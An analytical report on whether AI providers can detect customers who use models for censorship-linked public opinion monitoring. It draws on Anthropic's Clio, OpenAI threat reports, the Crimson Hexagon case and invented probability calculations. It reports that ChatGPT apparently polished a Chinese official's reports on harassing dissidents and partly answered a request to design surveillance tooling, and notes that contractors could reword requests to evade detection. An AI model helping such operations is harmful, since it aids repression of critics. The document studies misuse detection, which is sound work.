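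Investigators can answer that the alternatives have drawbacks for these users too. If the model judged single messages more strictly, it would refuse many of these users, and without automated summaries, employees would have to read more of their conversations. Anthropic has also used Clio to discover that its filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with a résumé and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked how much damage a monster could do. Anthropic says it does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster, though a human reviewer who doesn't know the Chinese monitoring industry may still misjudge a cluster.

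### Topic detection by another name

The tools that would search for the contractor work much as the contractor's own tools do.

| Step | Monitoring contractor | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Copies public posts | Takes a sample of users' conversations |
| Group | Sorts posts by subject | Sorts conversations by subject |
| Notice growth | Detects a volume burst | Shows how fast each cluster is growing |
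| Interpret | Identifies the event | Gives each cluster a title and summary |
| Judge | Grades the risk | Scores the cluster for safety |
| Act | Reports to an official | Passes accounts to staff, who may ban them |

The provider's material is more private than the complaints, which the town's residents posted in public. A government that could compel the provider to hand over the results would learn what people were asking about before they had published anything. Tamkin and colleagues recognize that others could misuse such a system to violate civil liberties, and they discussed government access to the data when they consulted civil society groups about Clio.

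The Clio paper argues that companies have grouped and mapped data this way for years, so the technique should be judged by whether each use is justified. It cites strict access controls, limits on how much data Anthropic collects and keeps, and Clio's inability to sort users by location. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's use, but it depends on who runs the tool and what they do with the results, and a monitoring contractor could defend its software in the same way. Anyone who accepts this defence also accepts that the technique alone doesn't determine whether the work is acceptable.

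The consequences also differ. A provider can close an account, whereas a county official can hide a nurse's video from the whole country and send the police to her home. But Anthropic also shares some of what it finds with authorities, so a user it wrongly suspected could lose more than access to Claude.

### What the provider cannot see

These tools do not cover some customers' activity. Anthropic runs safety-focused Clio on only part of the traffic from its API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. It excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations whose contracts bar it from retaining their data. A contractor with an automated morning report would probably use the API. The provider can reply that it gives such contracts only to customers it has reason to trust, but that makes the decision to trust them more important.

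A provider also sees only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators seldom limit themselves to one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model. If the contractor summarized posts with one company's model and translated them with another's, each company would see half of the pattern.

Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50, disguised as the spontaneous views of ordinary people. Tips don't help once the work moves to a model on the user's own machines. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant but could do nothing about the finished platform, because it ran on local models.

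Even a complete record of one account would not show the deletion itself because, as Tamkin and colleagues note, Clio cannot capture what people do after a conversation.

### What a system would have to look for

Somebody therefore has to tell the system which patterns in conversations suggest that a report will lead to deletions. Anthropic's ban on censorship on behalf of governments offers a starting point. To enforce it from a summary of an account's activity, a reviewer would need signs that the user works for a government, picks out particular posts or people, and expects somebody to remove them.

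Several things could count as signs:

- reports addressed to a propaganda department or an internet office;
- grades for political risk, where a health office would grade medical urgency;
- links and usernames that a reader who only wanted the overall picture would not need;
- nicknames that the model explained in the morning and that reappear in a keyword list by the afternoon;
- later requests to count how many of the listed posts had disappeared.

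Censorship researchers would show some of these signs too, but several signs together, repeated for weeks, would be harder to explain. The subjects of the requests also matter. A health office would probably lose interest in the town once the air was clean, while a monitoring contractor would move on to a land dispute and then a teachers' strike.

A contractor who only writes summaries might show just the first two signs. The provider would have to decide whether political monitoring for such an office is itself a violation, or only becomes one when somebody uses it to choose posts for removal. In the public opinion case, Anthropic treated the work as surveillance, which its rules forbid separately, so it did not have to show that anyone deleted anything. The briefings tracked named dissidents and organizations, which made surveillance easier to establish. The note about the almond weather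 names nobody, so the same reasoning might not cover it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its threat reports that it looks for monitoring used to delete content. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), OpenAI described its task as stopping authoritarian regimes from using AI to coerce critics, surveil communities or covertly interfere in democracies. That could include some of this monitoring, and OpenAI has banned accounts that wanted help designing social media monitoring systems, but the statement does not mention censorship. Anthropic has a team that monitors use to enforce its policy, presumably including the ban on censorship. However, its September 2026 report sorts misuse into seven areas, from cyberattacks to weapons, and censorship is not one of them.

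Two cases in that report do involve attempts to get speech removed. An operation aligned with the Chinese government planned mass complaints against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, and an Iranian unit used Claude to build a bot that reported Telegram accounts in bulk. Anthropic classed both as surveillance. The companies may be looking for less obvious forms of this work without saying so, since contractors could use a published list of warning signs to avoid detection.

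## The case for judging the customer and the end use

A contractor that knew the warning signs could reword its requests, but it would still be selling its reports to a county propaganda department. Many human rights groups therefore look at the client first. They treat a task such as grouping posts by topic as neutral and argue that control has to depend on who receives the output and what they do with it. Governments already handle some exports this way. They may let a manufacturer ship a precision lathe to a buyer that makes car parts but not to one that makes missiles.

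A provider that took this view would write the summary of the almond weather for the health office and refuse it to the contractor, even if both sent the same words. Honest users would not have to phrase their requests carefully to avoid suspicion. But the provider would have to learn things about its customers that some would rather hide.

### What a provider can check

Identity is the easiest thing to check. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organizations for a government-issued ID before letting them use some of its advanced models through its API. An ID shows who opened an account, but not who pays that person for the morning reports.

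A provider can go further with contract terms that require a monitoring company to name its government clients, impose the provider's rules on them and allow audits. It can also ask whether any client has the power to order removals, and whether the company's reports include links to individual posts. Such terms only matter if the provider can discover a breach and is willing to lose the customer.

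Regional blocks don't require providers to investigate individual customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from regions it does not serve. Some users get around these blocks. The blocks also shut out both a doctor in the invented town and the county internet office, and they don't stop a censor in a country the provider serves.

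### Due diligence and the UN Guiding Principles

The most widely accepted standard for such decisions is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding. Under them, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways its business could harm people, acting on what it finds, tracking whether those actions work and reporting on them publicly. What the company should do about a particular harm depends on how closely it is involved.

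| Involvement | Example from the invented town | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | The platform hides the nurse's video | Stop, and help to repair the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | The contractor lists posts to remove | Stop its own part, press others to stop theirs, and help to repair the harm |
| A business relationship links it to the harm | The provider's model wrote the contractor's summary | Press the contractor to change, and consider ending the relationship |

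A company can move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, later described a continuum that depends on how far the company enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and what it did in response. A provider that unknowingly summarizes posts for a contractor is probably only linked to the deletions. The provider has a much weaker excuse if its investigators find the contractor's reports to the propaganda department and it keeps the account open. A provider that refuses to look could still be contributing to the harm, because the test includes what it should have known.

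ASPI, the think tank behind the study of Chinese AI described earlier, wants governments to make some of this compulsory. Its *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* calls on democracies to require transparency and due diligence throughout the AI supply chain, particularly from vendors of sentiment analysis and public opinion management tools. It also recommends limiting exports of surveillance and "opinion-shaping" technology. It argues that governments should refuse to buy opaque or politically filtered models and should protect the researchers and journalists who test AI systems from lawsuits and threats.

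A due diligence law in Europe or Australia could bind a Western company that supplied a Chinese monitoring contractor, but not the contractor itself if it sells only in China. ASPI also asks governments to favor "open and inspectable" AI systems. If that includes open-weight models, it conflicts with the rest of the plan, because a developer that lets anyone download its model has no customer to investigate.

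### Crimson Hexagon

In 2018, Facebook had to judge a customer of this kind, the social listening company Crimson Hexagon. The Harvard Crimson's *Facebook Suspends Crimson Hexagon* reports that Gary King, who led the 2013 study of Chinese censorship, co-founded the company in 2007. Its customers included Adidas, General Motors and Paramount Pictures, and it claimed to hold more than a trillion posts. King and his colleagues had used its technology to study censors.

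In July 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Crimson Hexagon also worked for governments. American agencies had given it 22 contracts since 2014, worth more than $800,000. Naked Security's *Crimson Hexagon banned by Facebook over user data concern* (2018) describes one with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which monitored online discussion for disaster-related purposes, much as the health office in the invented town might. A deal with the US immigration enforcement agency fell through after Twitter resisted the use of its data. A Russian nonprofit with ties to the Kremlin had paid the company to study what people thought of President Putin's government.

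The most serious claim was about Turkey. The Journal's sources said that Turkey had used the platform "in its decision in 2014 to briefly shut down Twitter amid public dissent", as quoted in ETCentric's *Facebook Suspends Analytics Firm Over Data Use Concerns*. Naked Security made the stronger claim that the deal led the government to that decision, but the Journal's wording supports only the claim that the platform informed the decision.

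The block began in March 2014, while recordings that appeared to implicate senior officials in corruption were spreading online. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2014* (2014) describes a sharp but brief rise in tweets from Turkey as users found ways around the block, which the regulator then closed off. The block ended on 3 April, after a Constitutional Court decision.

Blocking a whole platform doesn't require finding particular posts, so monitoring could only have helped officials decide whether and when to act. They also had a reason that needed no monitoring. The finance minister, Mehmet Simsek, said Twitter had ignored court orders to remove content, according to The Next Web's *Turkish minister says Twitter was blocked for acting above the law*. It is unclear what officials looked at on the platform or how much it influenced them.

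Facebook had banned the use of its data for government surveillance in March 2017. Civil liberties groups pressed for the ban after an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) report on police monitoring of protesters. Geofeedia, another analytics company, had used data from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter to map posts from protest areas live. The maps helped to identify protesters, some of whom were then arrested. When the Journal asked about Crimson Hexagon, Facebook said it had not known about some of the contracts. It suspended the company on 20 July 2018.

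Crimson Hexagon's chief technology officer, Chris Bingham, replied that the company collected only public posts "that anyone can access". In a blog post quoted by Euronews' *Facebook suspends another data firm for possible violations* (2018), he wrote that government clients could use the platform only for approved purposes, which had never included surveillance. He said these clients, like companies, wanted "a broad-based and aggregate understanding" of public opinion. According to NDTV (2018), he also said the company vetted potential government customers to make sure they complied with the rules of data partners such as Facebook.

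The company later described its vetting differently. In a statement quoted by BGR, its chief financial officer, Dan Shore, wrote that the company had historically vetted governments much like other customers, to understand their plans "in order to make them successful". A sales team would ask about a customer's plans for the same reason, and a client with bad intentions could answer truthfully.

Facebook restored the company's access in stages, fully by 15 August. Crimson Hexagon said the investigation had found no use of Facebook data for government surveillance, according to CNN (2018). It also said that, to its knowledge, no government had used its platform to spy on "any individual or group". It promised to monitor government clients continuously but did not explain how, as VentureBeat reported in *Analytics firm Crimson Hexagon regains Facebook access following scrutiny over government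 contracts*. That October it announced a merger with Brandwatch, one of the Western firms that ChinaFile compares with Chinese monitoring contractors.

Even if all of this is true, the report about Turkey could still be accurate. Officials can learn from totals whether the public is turning against them, without watching individuals. Facebook's rule was about surveillance, so an investigation under it could clear a company that had helped a government decide to censor. An AI provider that checked its customers only for surveillance could miss the same kind of help.

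The case also shows how little a supplier may know about its customers' clients. Facebook learned about some of the contracts from a newspaper. AdExchanger's *Crimson Hexagon Regains Partial Access To Facebook And Instagram, Investigation Is Ongoing* explains that Facebook could see little or nothing of what a partner did with data once it had left the platform. An AI provider is somewhat better placed, because a contractor that uses its model has to send it each new batch of posts. The provider can compare what a customer promised with how the customer uses the account.

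Some people in advertising objected to the investigation. In AdExchanger's *Crimson Hexagon’s Plight In Five Words*, Kieley Taylor of the media-buying company GroupM found it "troubling" that Facebook would examine a partner's contracts when the partner had apparently collected the data properly, and wondered how anyone would enforce such a policy. Melissa Parrish of the research firm Forrester said in the same article that permanently cutting off Crimson Hexagon would almost certainly mean cutting off the whole social listening industry, then worth about $1 billion. A rule against monitoring for governments would be similarly broad, since it would cut off the emergency agency along with the censor.

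### What courts can enforce

Victims of repression might hope to win damages from companies that do not check their customers. The best-known attempt in the United States concerned China's Golden Shield, a system for monitoring internet users. In 2011 members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement sued Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, for helping the Chinese government to identify and torture believers.

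The plaintiffs lost on 23 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). They had sued Cisco under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal courts over certain violations of international law. The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new grounds for lawsuits under the statute, which ended the claim that Cisco had aided and abetted the abuses. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this law covers people who subject someone to torture but not those who aid and abet them.

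The Court did not clear Cisco of wrongdoing. No court has tried the allegations, and Cisco denies customizing its products to help repression. According to Justice Sotomayor's dissent, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco did much more than sell ordinary routers. They said that Cisco promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, that believers were labeled "viruses" in its internal files, and that its engineers in California built tools to recognize believers from their patterns of internet use.

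If these two laws give victims no claim over such deliberate help, they give none over a summary that a model wrote for a contractor. Even a law that expressly covers aiding and abetting might not make the provider liable. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), victims' relatives used an antiterrorism law of that kind to sue social media companies whose services the Islamic State had used. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, largely because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else. A provider that built a special tool for grading unrest in Chinese counties would have a weaker defense than one whose general-purpose model happened to summarize the posts.

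CFR's *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that the decision frees American companies to aid repression abroad. Its author had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The title overstates the ruling's effect, since Congress can still create a right to sue and the government can still restrict exports. But for now, a provider that wants to avoid serving censors must rely mainly on its own rules.

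Anthropic's dispute with the US defense department, now called the Department of War, tested whether a provider can hold to such rules against a powerful customer. In January 2026 the department asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, including one for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. It argued that the government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine such "individually innocuous data" into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Counts, translations and explained nicknames can be combined in the same way. The department designated the company a supply chain risk, and in August a federal judge ruled this unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic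 supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* notes that the surveillance dispute concerned only Americans, so that exception would not have protected the nurse in the invented town.

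### Who counts as a censor

A provider that judges customers has to decide which governments are censoring. Democratic governments also monitor posts and ask platforms to remove some of them, so a provider that refuses only the Chinese office needs a better reason than the country it belongs to.

Britain set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019. The unit looked for false claims in public posts, at first about elections and later about COVID-19, and referred some posts to the platforms. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records showing that government units working on disinformation had logged criticism of pandemic policy by politicians, academics and journalists. Critics objected that the government was secretly collecting its opponents' views while in direct contact with the companies that could silence them. The government replied that the unit tracked trends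 rather than individuals, that it referred only posts that seemed to break a platform's own rules, and that the platform decided what to do about them. Crimson Hexagon had defended itself similarly in 2018, stressing public posts and aggregate opinion. The government later renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team.

In the United States, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to act against posts about COVID-19 and elections. The plaintiffs described a pressure campaign to suppress lawful opinions, some on questions scientists had not settled. The officials' defenders said that a government must be able to tell a platform about a dangerous false cure, and that platforms had often refused such requests. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they had not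 shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the restrictions on their posts or would probably cause more. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Alito, in dissent, thought they had coerced Facebook.

The European Union has turned such referrals into a formal procedure. Under its Digital Services Act, a national regulator can name an organization a "trusted flagger" if the organization has expertise in illegal content and is independent of the platforms. Charities and police units can both qualify. Platforms must handle trusted flaggers' notices first, but they decide whether to remove the post. Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful posts to avoid heavy fines for breaking the Act. They also fear that some countries define illegal speech too broadly. Defenders reply that trusted flaggers may report only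 illegal content, must publish annual reports and can lose their status. Users can also challenge a removal, first with the platform and then before an independent body.

### Tests that might tell them apart

These disputes depend mostly on whether a law forbids the post, whether its author can appeal, whether the public can see what the government asked for, and whether the platform can refuse. The table applies these questions to the almond weather and to the British and European arrangements.

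| Test | Chinese county office | British unit | EU trusted flaggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Broad rules that can cover almost any unwelcome post | Referred posts for breaking platforms' rules, even if they were lawful | Illegal content only |
| Appeal | No independent body to overrule the order | Through the platform, if the user learned of the removal | Platform, independent body or court |
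| Transparency | Directives are secret | Little published about individual referrals | Annual reports on notices |
| Compulsion | The state can punish or close the platform | The platform could refuse | The platform can refuse a notice, but risks fines if it neglects its duties |

Whether a law permits the removal is a poor test on its own, because Chinese law permits nearly all of the deletions described earlier. International human rights law is stricter, requiring that a restriction on speech rest on a clear law, serve a legitimate purpose such as public health, and go no further than necessary. Deleting a recipe for a poisonous cure could pass that test, but hiding the nurse's video would not. The British unit raises a different problem, because a government that refers lawful posts for breaking a platform's rules may get speech removed that it could not have banned.

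People who believe a platform was simply enforcing its own rules have no reason to complain to a court about a government official. A right to appeal is therefore of little use without transparency, and the British unit did poorly on transparency. The public learned much of what it knows about American officials' requests from lawsuits.

Compulsion comes closest to Batke and Edelson's definition of censorship, but it is hard to measure. Weibo disobeyed some of the directives it received, but nobody would call its obedience to the rest voluntary. An American platform that rejects half of an official's requests may still have granted some of the others because it feared new regulation.

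On these tests, the Chinese office clearly differs from the European system, and the British unit falls somewhere between them. A provider could act on that difference, for example by serving only government clients that publish their referrals and cannot punish platforms for refusing them. If a British official asked Claude to pick out posts that broke Facebook's rules, the official could cite the exemption for content moderation in Anthropic's policy, and Big Brother Watch the ban on censorship for governments.

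The right judgment about a customer can also change after it signs up. In February 2014, a provider vetting a Turkish government client would have found an elected government and a constitutional court willing to overrule it. The next month, the government blocked Twitter for two weeks. That client could easily have passed a single check at the start of the contract, so the provider would have to keep checking, as Crimson Hexagon promised to do in 2018.

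## What a single request can reveal

Between formal checks, a provider learns about a customer mainly from the customer's requests. The three views disagree first about how much a single request reveals. If one request is usually enough to recognize a censor, the model can refuse it, and the provider doesn't have to review accounts or ask contractors to name their clients. Otherwise, a provider that judges each request separately will help most of the censors who use its model.

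OpenAI's threat reports describe what users with apparent links to the Chinese state asked ChatGPT to do. They allow a partial test, because in each case readers can compare what someone could have concluded from one message alone with what investigators concluded from all their evidence.

### Protest notices and a sales pitch

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts it called "Peer Review". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that the operators looked up public information about American think tanks and foreign politicians. They had ChatGPT read and translate screenshots of English-language documents, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. They requested short comments about dissident groups such as Falun Gong, sometimes in the voice of an English speaker called "Thompson". They also edited sales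 material for a monitoring tool, the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", and a separate account debugged code that seemed intended to run it.

A request to translate a protest announcement reveals almost nothing about the sender. A Uyghur student in Germany might want her parents to read it. A reporter might need the translation for an article, and a shopkeeper on the route might read Chinese better than English.

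The sales pitch was far more revealing. It described a tool that collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, looked especially for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The operators asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that these findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Anyone who asks for a spelling check on that text also reveals the tool's purpose, client and targets. A journalist might submit a leaked copy, but few other honest people would have one.

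The code is harder to attribute. A program that downloads posts and has a language model analyze them could belong to any social listening company, unless a comment in the code names a security service. Nover writes in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* that the debugging alerted OpenAI, but OpenAI does not say in its own report which request first alerted it.

Only a comparison of the accounts showed that the work was connected. The operators wrote in Chinese, worked during mainland Chinese business hours, and sent requests in a volume and variety consistent with typing by hand. Read alongside the sales pitch, the translated protest notices look like samples of what the tool was supposed to find, though OpenAI does not draw that conclusion. OpenAI could not determine whether the documents were authentic or how the operators had obtained them. It also could not verify that the tool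 worked as advertised or that anyone had deployed the code, and a sales pitch is weak evidence of what a product has done.

OpenAI banned the accounts under its rules against communications surveillance and unauthorized monitoring of individuals. The protests took place abroad, the tool monitored foreign platforms, and nothing in the case links the tool to the deletion of any post.

### A daily news summary

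In October 2025 OpenAI described several more users who appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. Some of their requests showed their purpose in a single message. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of people's movements.

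Two other requests were more ambiguous. One user asked who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. Reporters often ask questions like these. ChatGPT answered with public information that didn't identify the funders or the organizers.

The request most like the summary of the almond weather came from a user who wanted ChatGPT to find and summarize each day's breaking news relevant to China, including sensitive subjects such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday. One such request shows little beyond an interest in Chinese politics, since diplomats, investors and exiles all want the same news. Seeing it every morning would add little, because people who follow the news tend to do so every day. The anniversary and the birthday are slightly better clues, because Chinese officials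 can prepare for both dates, but an exile newsletter would cover them too.

Something else must therefore have connected this user to a government, perhaps another request, a detail of the account or a tip, but OpenAI does not say what. OpenAI wrote that the accounts in this group broke its policies on national security uses, which depend partly on who the customer is. It also compared this kind of research to an ordinary internet search. A model given only the request for news would have had no good reason to refuse it, so this case favors judging the customer.

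OpenAI called these cases a "limited snapshot". They were a selection of its bans, and the activity appeared to come from individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used the probe or the warning model. CNN noted that suspected state users often give AI fairly mundane work, such as processing data or polishing language.

### Reports to a superior

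OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the most detailed case, which concerns a single account it links to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. One of the draft plan's six parts suggested sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, and that request alone was enough for it to do so because the draft spelled out the deception.

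At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. Most of the user's activity consisted of asking for edits to periodic reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

It is not entirely clear that ChatGPT made the edits. OpenAI's summary says the user "used ChatGPT to edit" the reports, but the full account mostly says that the user asked for edits, and it reproduces no edited text. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter about the case, also mentions only a request for help. Journalists interpreted the case differently. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* describes a user who continuously edited and polished the updates with ChatGPT. CyberScoop's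 *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* first says an official "attempted" to have reports reviewed, then describes an account that regularly used ChatGPT to do so.

ChatGPT probably polished the reports. OpenAI highlights the refused plan but mentions no refusal of the reports, and a user is unlikely to have kept submitting reports if the model rejected them all. If so, the model had enough information to identify the reports, since a careful reader would have recognized a report on harassing dissidents. One guess is that the model treated the editing as harmless because it changed only the wording of a text about things already done. Whatever the reason, the case shows that a request can reveal its purpose without being refused. A test of request-level policy therefore has to measure both whether a request reveals its purpose and whether the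 model refuses it.

Lyngaas's *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* reports that OpenAI banned the user after discovering the activity, and compares the account to a diary. OpenAI could match some entries with online posts, including a rare hashtag about Takaichi. It could neither prove nor disprove the rest, some of which concerned offline events or records that only the platforms hold.

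People who write to their superiors also have reason to exaggerate. One report claimed that 300 operators worked in a single province. Another recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The second report is easier to believe because it makes the unit look ineffective.

### False complaints

Some of the user's reports described attempts to get critics' posts and accounts removed from foreign platforms. A Chinese official can have the province instruct Weibo to remove posts, but X doesn't take such instructions. X does let users report rule violations, so the operators tried to make their targets appear to break its rules.

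According to the reports, operators posted abusive replies to tweets by Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, and provoked him into arguing. They then filed thousands of complaints about his answers, hoping X's automated systems would act against him. They also created dozens of accounts that resembled his, so that people who searched for him would find the fakes.

The reports claimed that X had restricted Hui's account as a result. When OpenAI looked on 29 November 2025, the account was restricted, and several imitations appeared in the search results instead. The account was still active the next day. But OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, and X may have restricted the account for another reason.

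Other complaints came with invented evidence. The user suggested some included AI-generated "screenshots" of supposed violations. A security official said in one report that operators had forged documents from an American county court and presented them to a platform to get something taken down. The official admitted they had not followed through but thought the attempt showed potential. The operators also claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan account on X, posting hostile comments, sending terrorist images in private messages and filing false reports.

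The staff of the Chinese county internet office also reported posts together from personal accounts, but could call on a higher office if that failed. If X removed a post after a false complaint, it would not be censoring under Batke and Edelson's definition, because no government had demanded anything of it. The operators would be censoring by getting X to remove the post as what it believed was moderation.

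This route to deletion depends less on monitoring than the invented town's workflow does. The operators started with people they already knew, so they didn't need a summary to find them. They needed a record of each target's posts, a good understanding of the platform's rules and a convincing complaint in English. An AI system can help with all of that through requests such as "Which rule does this reply break?" or "Translate this complaint". A victim of real harassment would send the same requests. Someone could detect the fraud only by also knowing that the complainant's colleagues provoked the reply, or by reading the operators' report to their superior.

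### Later cases in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups of accounts that likely originated in China. Both mainly produced propaganda, but some of their other requests resembled public opinion monitoring.

Users in one group repeatedly asked for assessments of the public opinion risk from protests, school bullying, petitions, traffic enforcement and crowd movements in Shanghai. A school or a consultant might want one or two of these assessments, but the combination of subjects and the vocabulary suggested to OpenAI that the users had ties to China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish which institution they served.

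The same group asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information from "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send risk alerts. The purpose was clear from the request, but ChatGPT didn't refuse it completely. It wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it.

The other group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members used ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, put X or YouTube links in front of them and format the results for a worksheet. This is a very ordinary request. OpenAI does not say what the lists were for, but a list of linked usernames would be useful for writing a monitoring report, sending insults or filing complaints. ChatGPT refused the group's request to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying,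 known online as "Teacher Li".

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which Russian accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for unspecified superiors about campaigns in Latin America. The case did not involve censorship, but the requests were similar. Such operators seem least careful in their paperwork. Staff have to explain to their boss what they did and why, so their reports often include the purpose that a translation or a count leaves out.

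OpenAI detected all of these cases and chose to publish them. A contractor who pastes in posts, asks for a summary and never mentions a client may not be among them, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often censors reveal their purpose. There may also be some bias in the other direction, since a user who made one openly repressive request, was refused and left might not have seemed worth a case study. OpenAI doesn't report how many requests most of these users sent before a revealing one, so it's impossible to tell from these cases how long a censor usually goes unnoticed.

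### From one cue to five

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a provider could learn from one cue in a request. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who ask an AI system to summarize a batch of posts works for a censor. The cue is wording typical of the Chinese monitoring industry, such as "public sentiment management". It appears in 60% of the censors' requests and 3% of everyone else's, so a censor's request is 20 times as likely to contain it.

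Most people who use the wording still don't work for a censor, because so few senders do. Of a million senders, only 100 work for a censor, and 60 of those use the wording. About 30,000 of the 999,900 honest senders use it too. The chance that someone who uses it works for a censor is therefore 60 in roughly 30,060, or about 0.2%. If the model refused everyone who used the wording, it would turn away about 500 honest people for each censor.

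Further cues raise the chance quickly if they are independent. Here that means that, among honest senders, people who show one cue are no likelier than others to show the next, and that the same holds among censors. The calculation starts from the odds, which are 1 to 9,999, and multiplies them by the ratio for each cue:

odds after the cues = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

| Cue (invented) | Times likelier from a censor | Chance that the sender works for a censor, so far |
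|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.01% |
| Wording of the monitoring industry | 20 | 0.2% |
| A grade for political risk | 10 | 2% |
| A link and username for every post | 5 | 9% |
| Posts from dozens of counties each morning | 10 | 50% |
| Chinese office hours, through a service that hides the user's location | 5 | 83% |

The five ratios multiply to 50,000, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 5 to 1, or 83%. One message could contain the first three cues, which raise the probability to only 9%. To find the last two, the provider has to look at the account. With these figures, a model that treated the sender as a censor after seeing only that message would be wrong ten times out of eleven. An investigator who drew the same conclusion from the whole account would usually be right.

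Real cues, however, are not independent. A company in Shanghai might track complaints about a hotel chain and warn its client when one touches on politics. Its analysts use the industry's wording, grade risks, keep links, cover dozens of counties and work Chinese office hours. An honest sender who shows the first cue may well be one of these analysts and show the other four. Suppose that, given the earlier cues, each later one is only twice as likely to come from a censor as from an honest sender. The ratios then multiply to 320, and the chance that the sender is a censor after all five cues is about 3%. An investigator who assumed independence would report 83% for the same account.

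Requests can also be stronger evidence of censorship together than separately. For example, a user might ask the model to explain a nickname in the morning, then include it in a list of terms to block that afternoon.

An explicit request can be enough on its own. For censors to make up half of the people who send a message, a censor must be about 10,000 times more likely than anyone else to send it. "Mark the posts we should ask the platform to delete, for the county propaganda department" may well reach that ratio, and so may the pitch for the Qianyue assistant. A request to translate a protest notice falls far short of it. Nobody has published measured ratios for any of these requests.

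The result also depends on the starting probability. Perhaps 1 in 50 people who summarize posts from Chinese county towns works for a censor. A single cue with a ratio of 20 would then raise the chance to 29%. But the provider has already used the subject of the posts to choose this group, so it cannot also count the subject as a cue. The monitoring industry's wording would probably be weaker evidence in this group as well, because more of the honest people in it would use that wording.

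Even if a provider correctly identified the sender, it would not know whether a given summary would contribute to a deletion. Suppose one in ten of a contractor's reports led to a deletion order. If the provider were 83% sure that the sender was such a contractor, the chance that a given summary would contribute to a deletion would be about 8%.

### The cost to honest users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider runs a detector on 10 million users, of whom 1,000 work for censors. The detector catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which would be impressive for such a vague kind of misuse. It flags 900 people who work for censors and 99,990 who don't, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged works for a censor. Regimes that search a whole population for dissidents have the same problem.

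Employees would then have to sort the flagged accounts. At ten minutes each, that would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight people. A large company could afford that. The bigger problem is that strangers would read the conversations of 100,000 people who did nothing wrong.

The 1% of users flagged by mistake would also be concentrated in certain groups. If 200,000 of the 10 million users write about Chinese public affairs and nearly all the mistakes fall on them, the detector would flag about half of that group, including many exiles, reporters and researchers.

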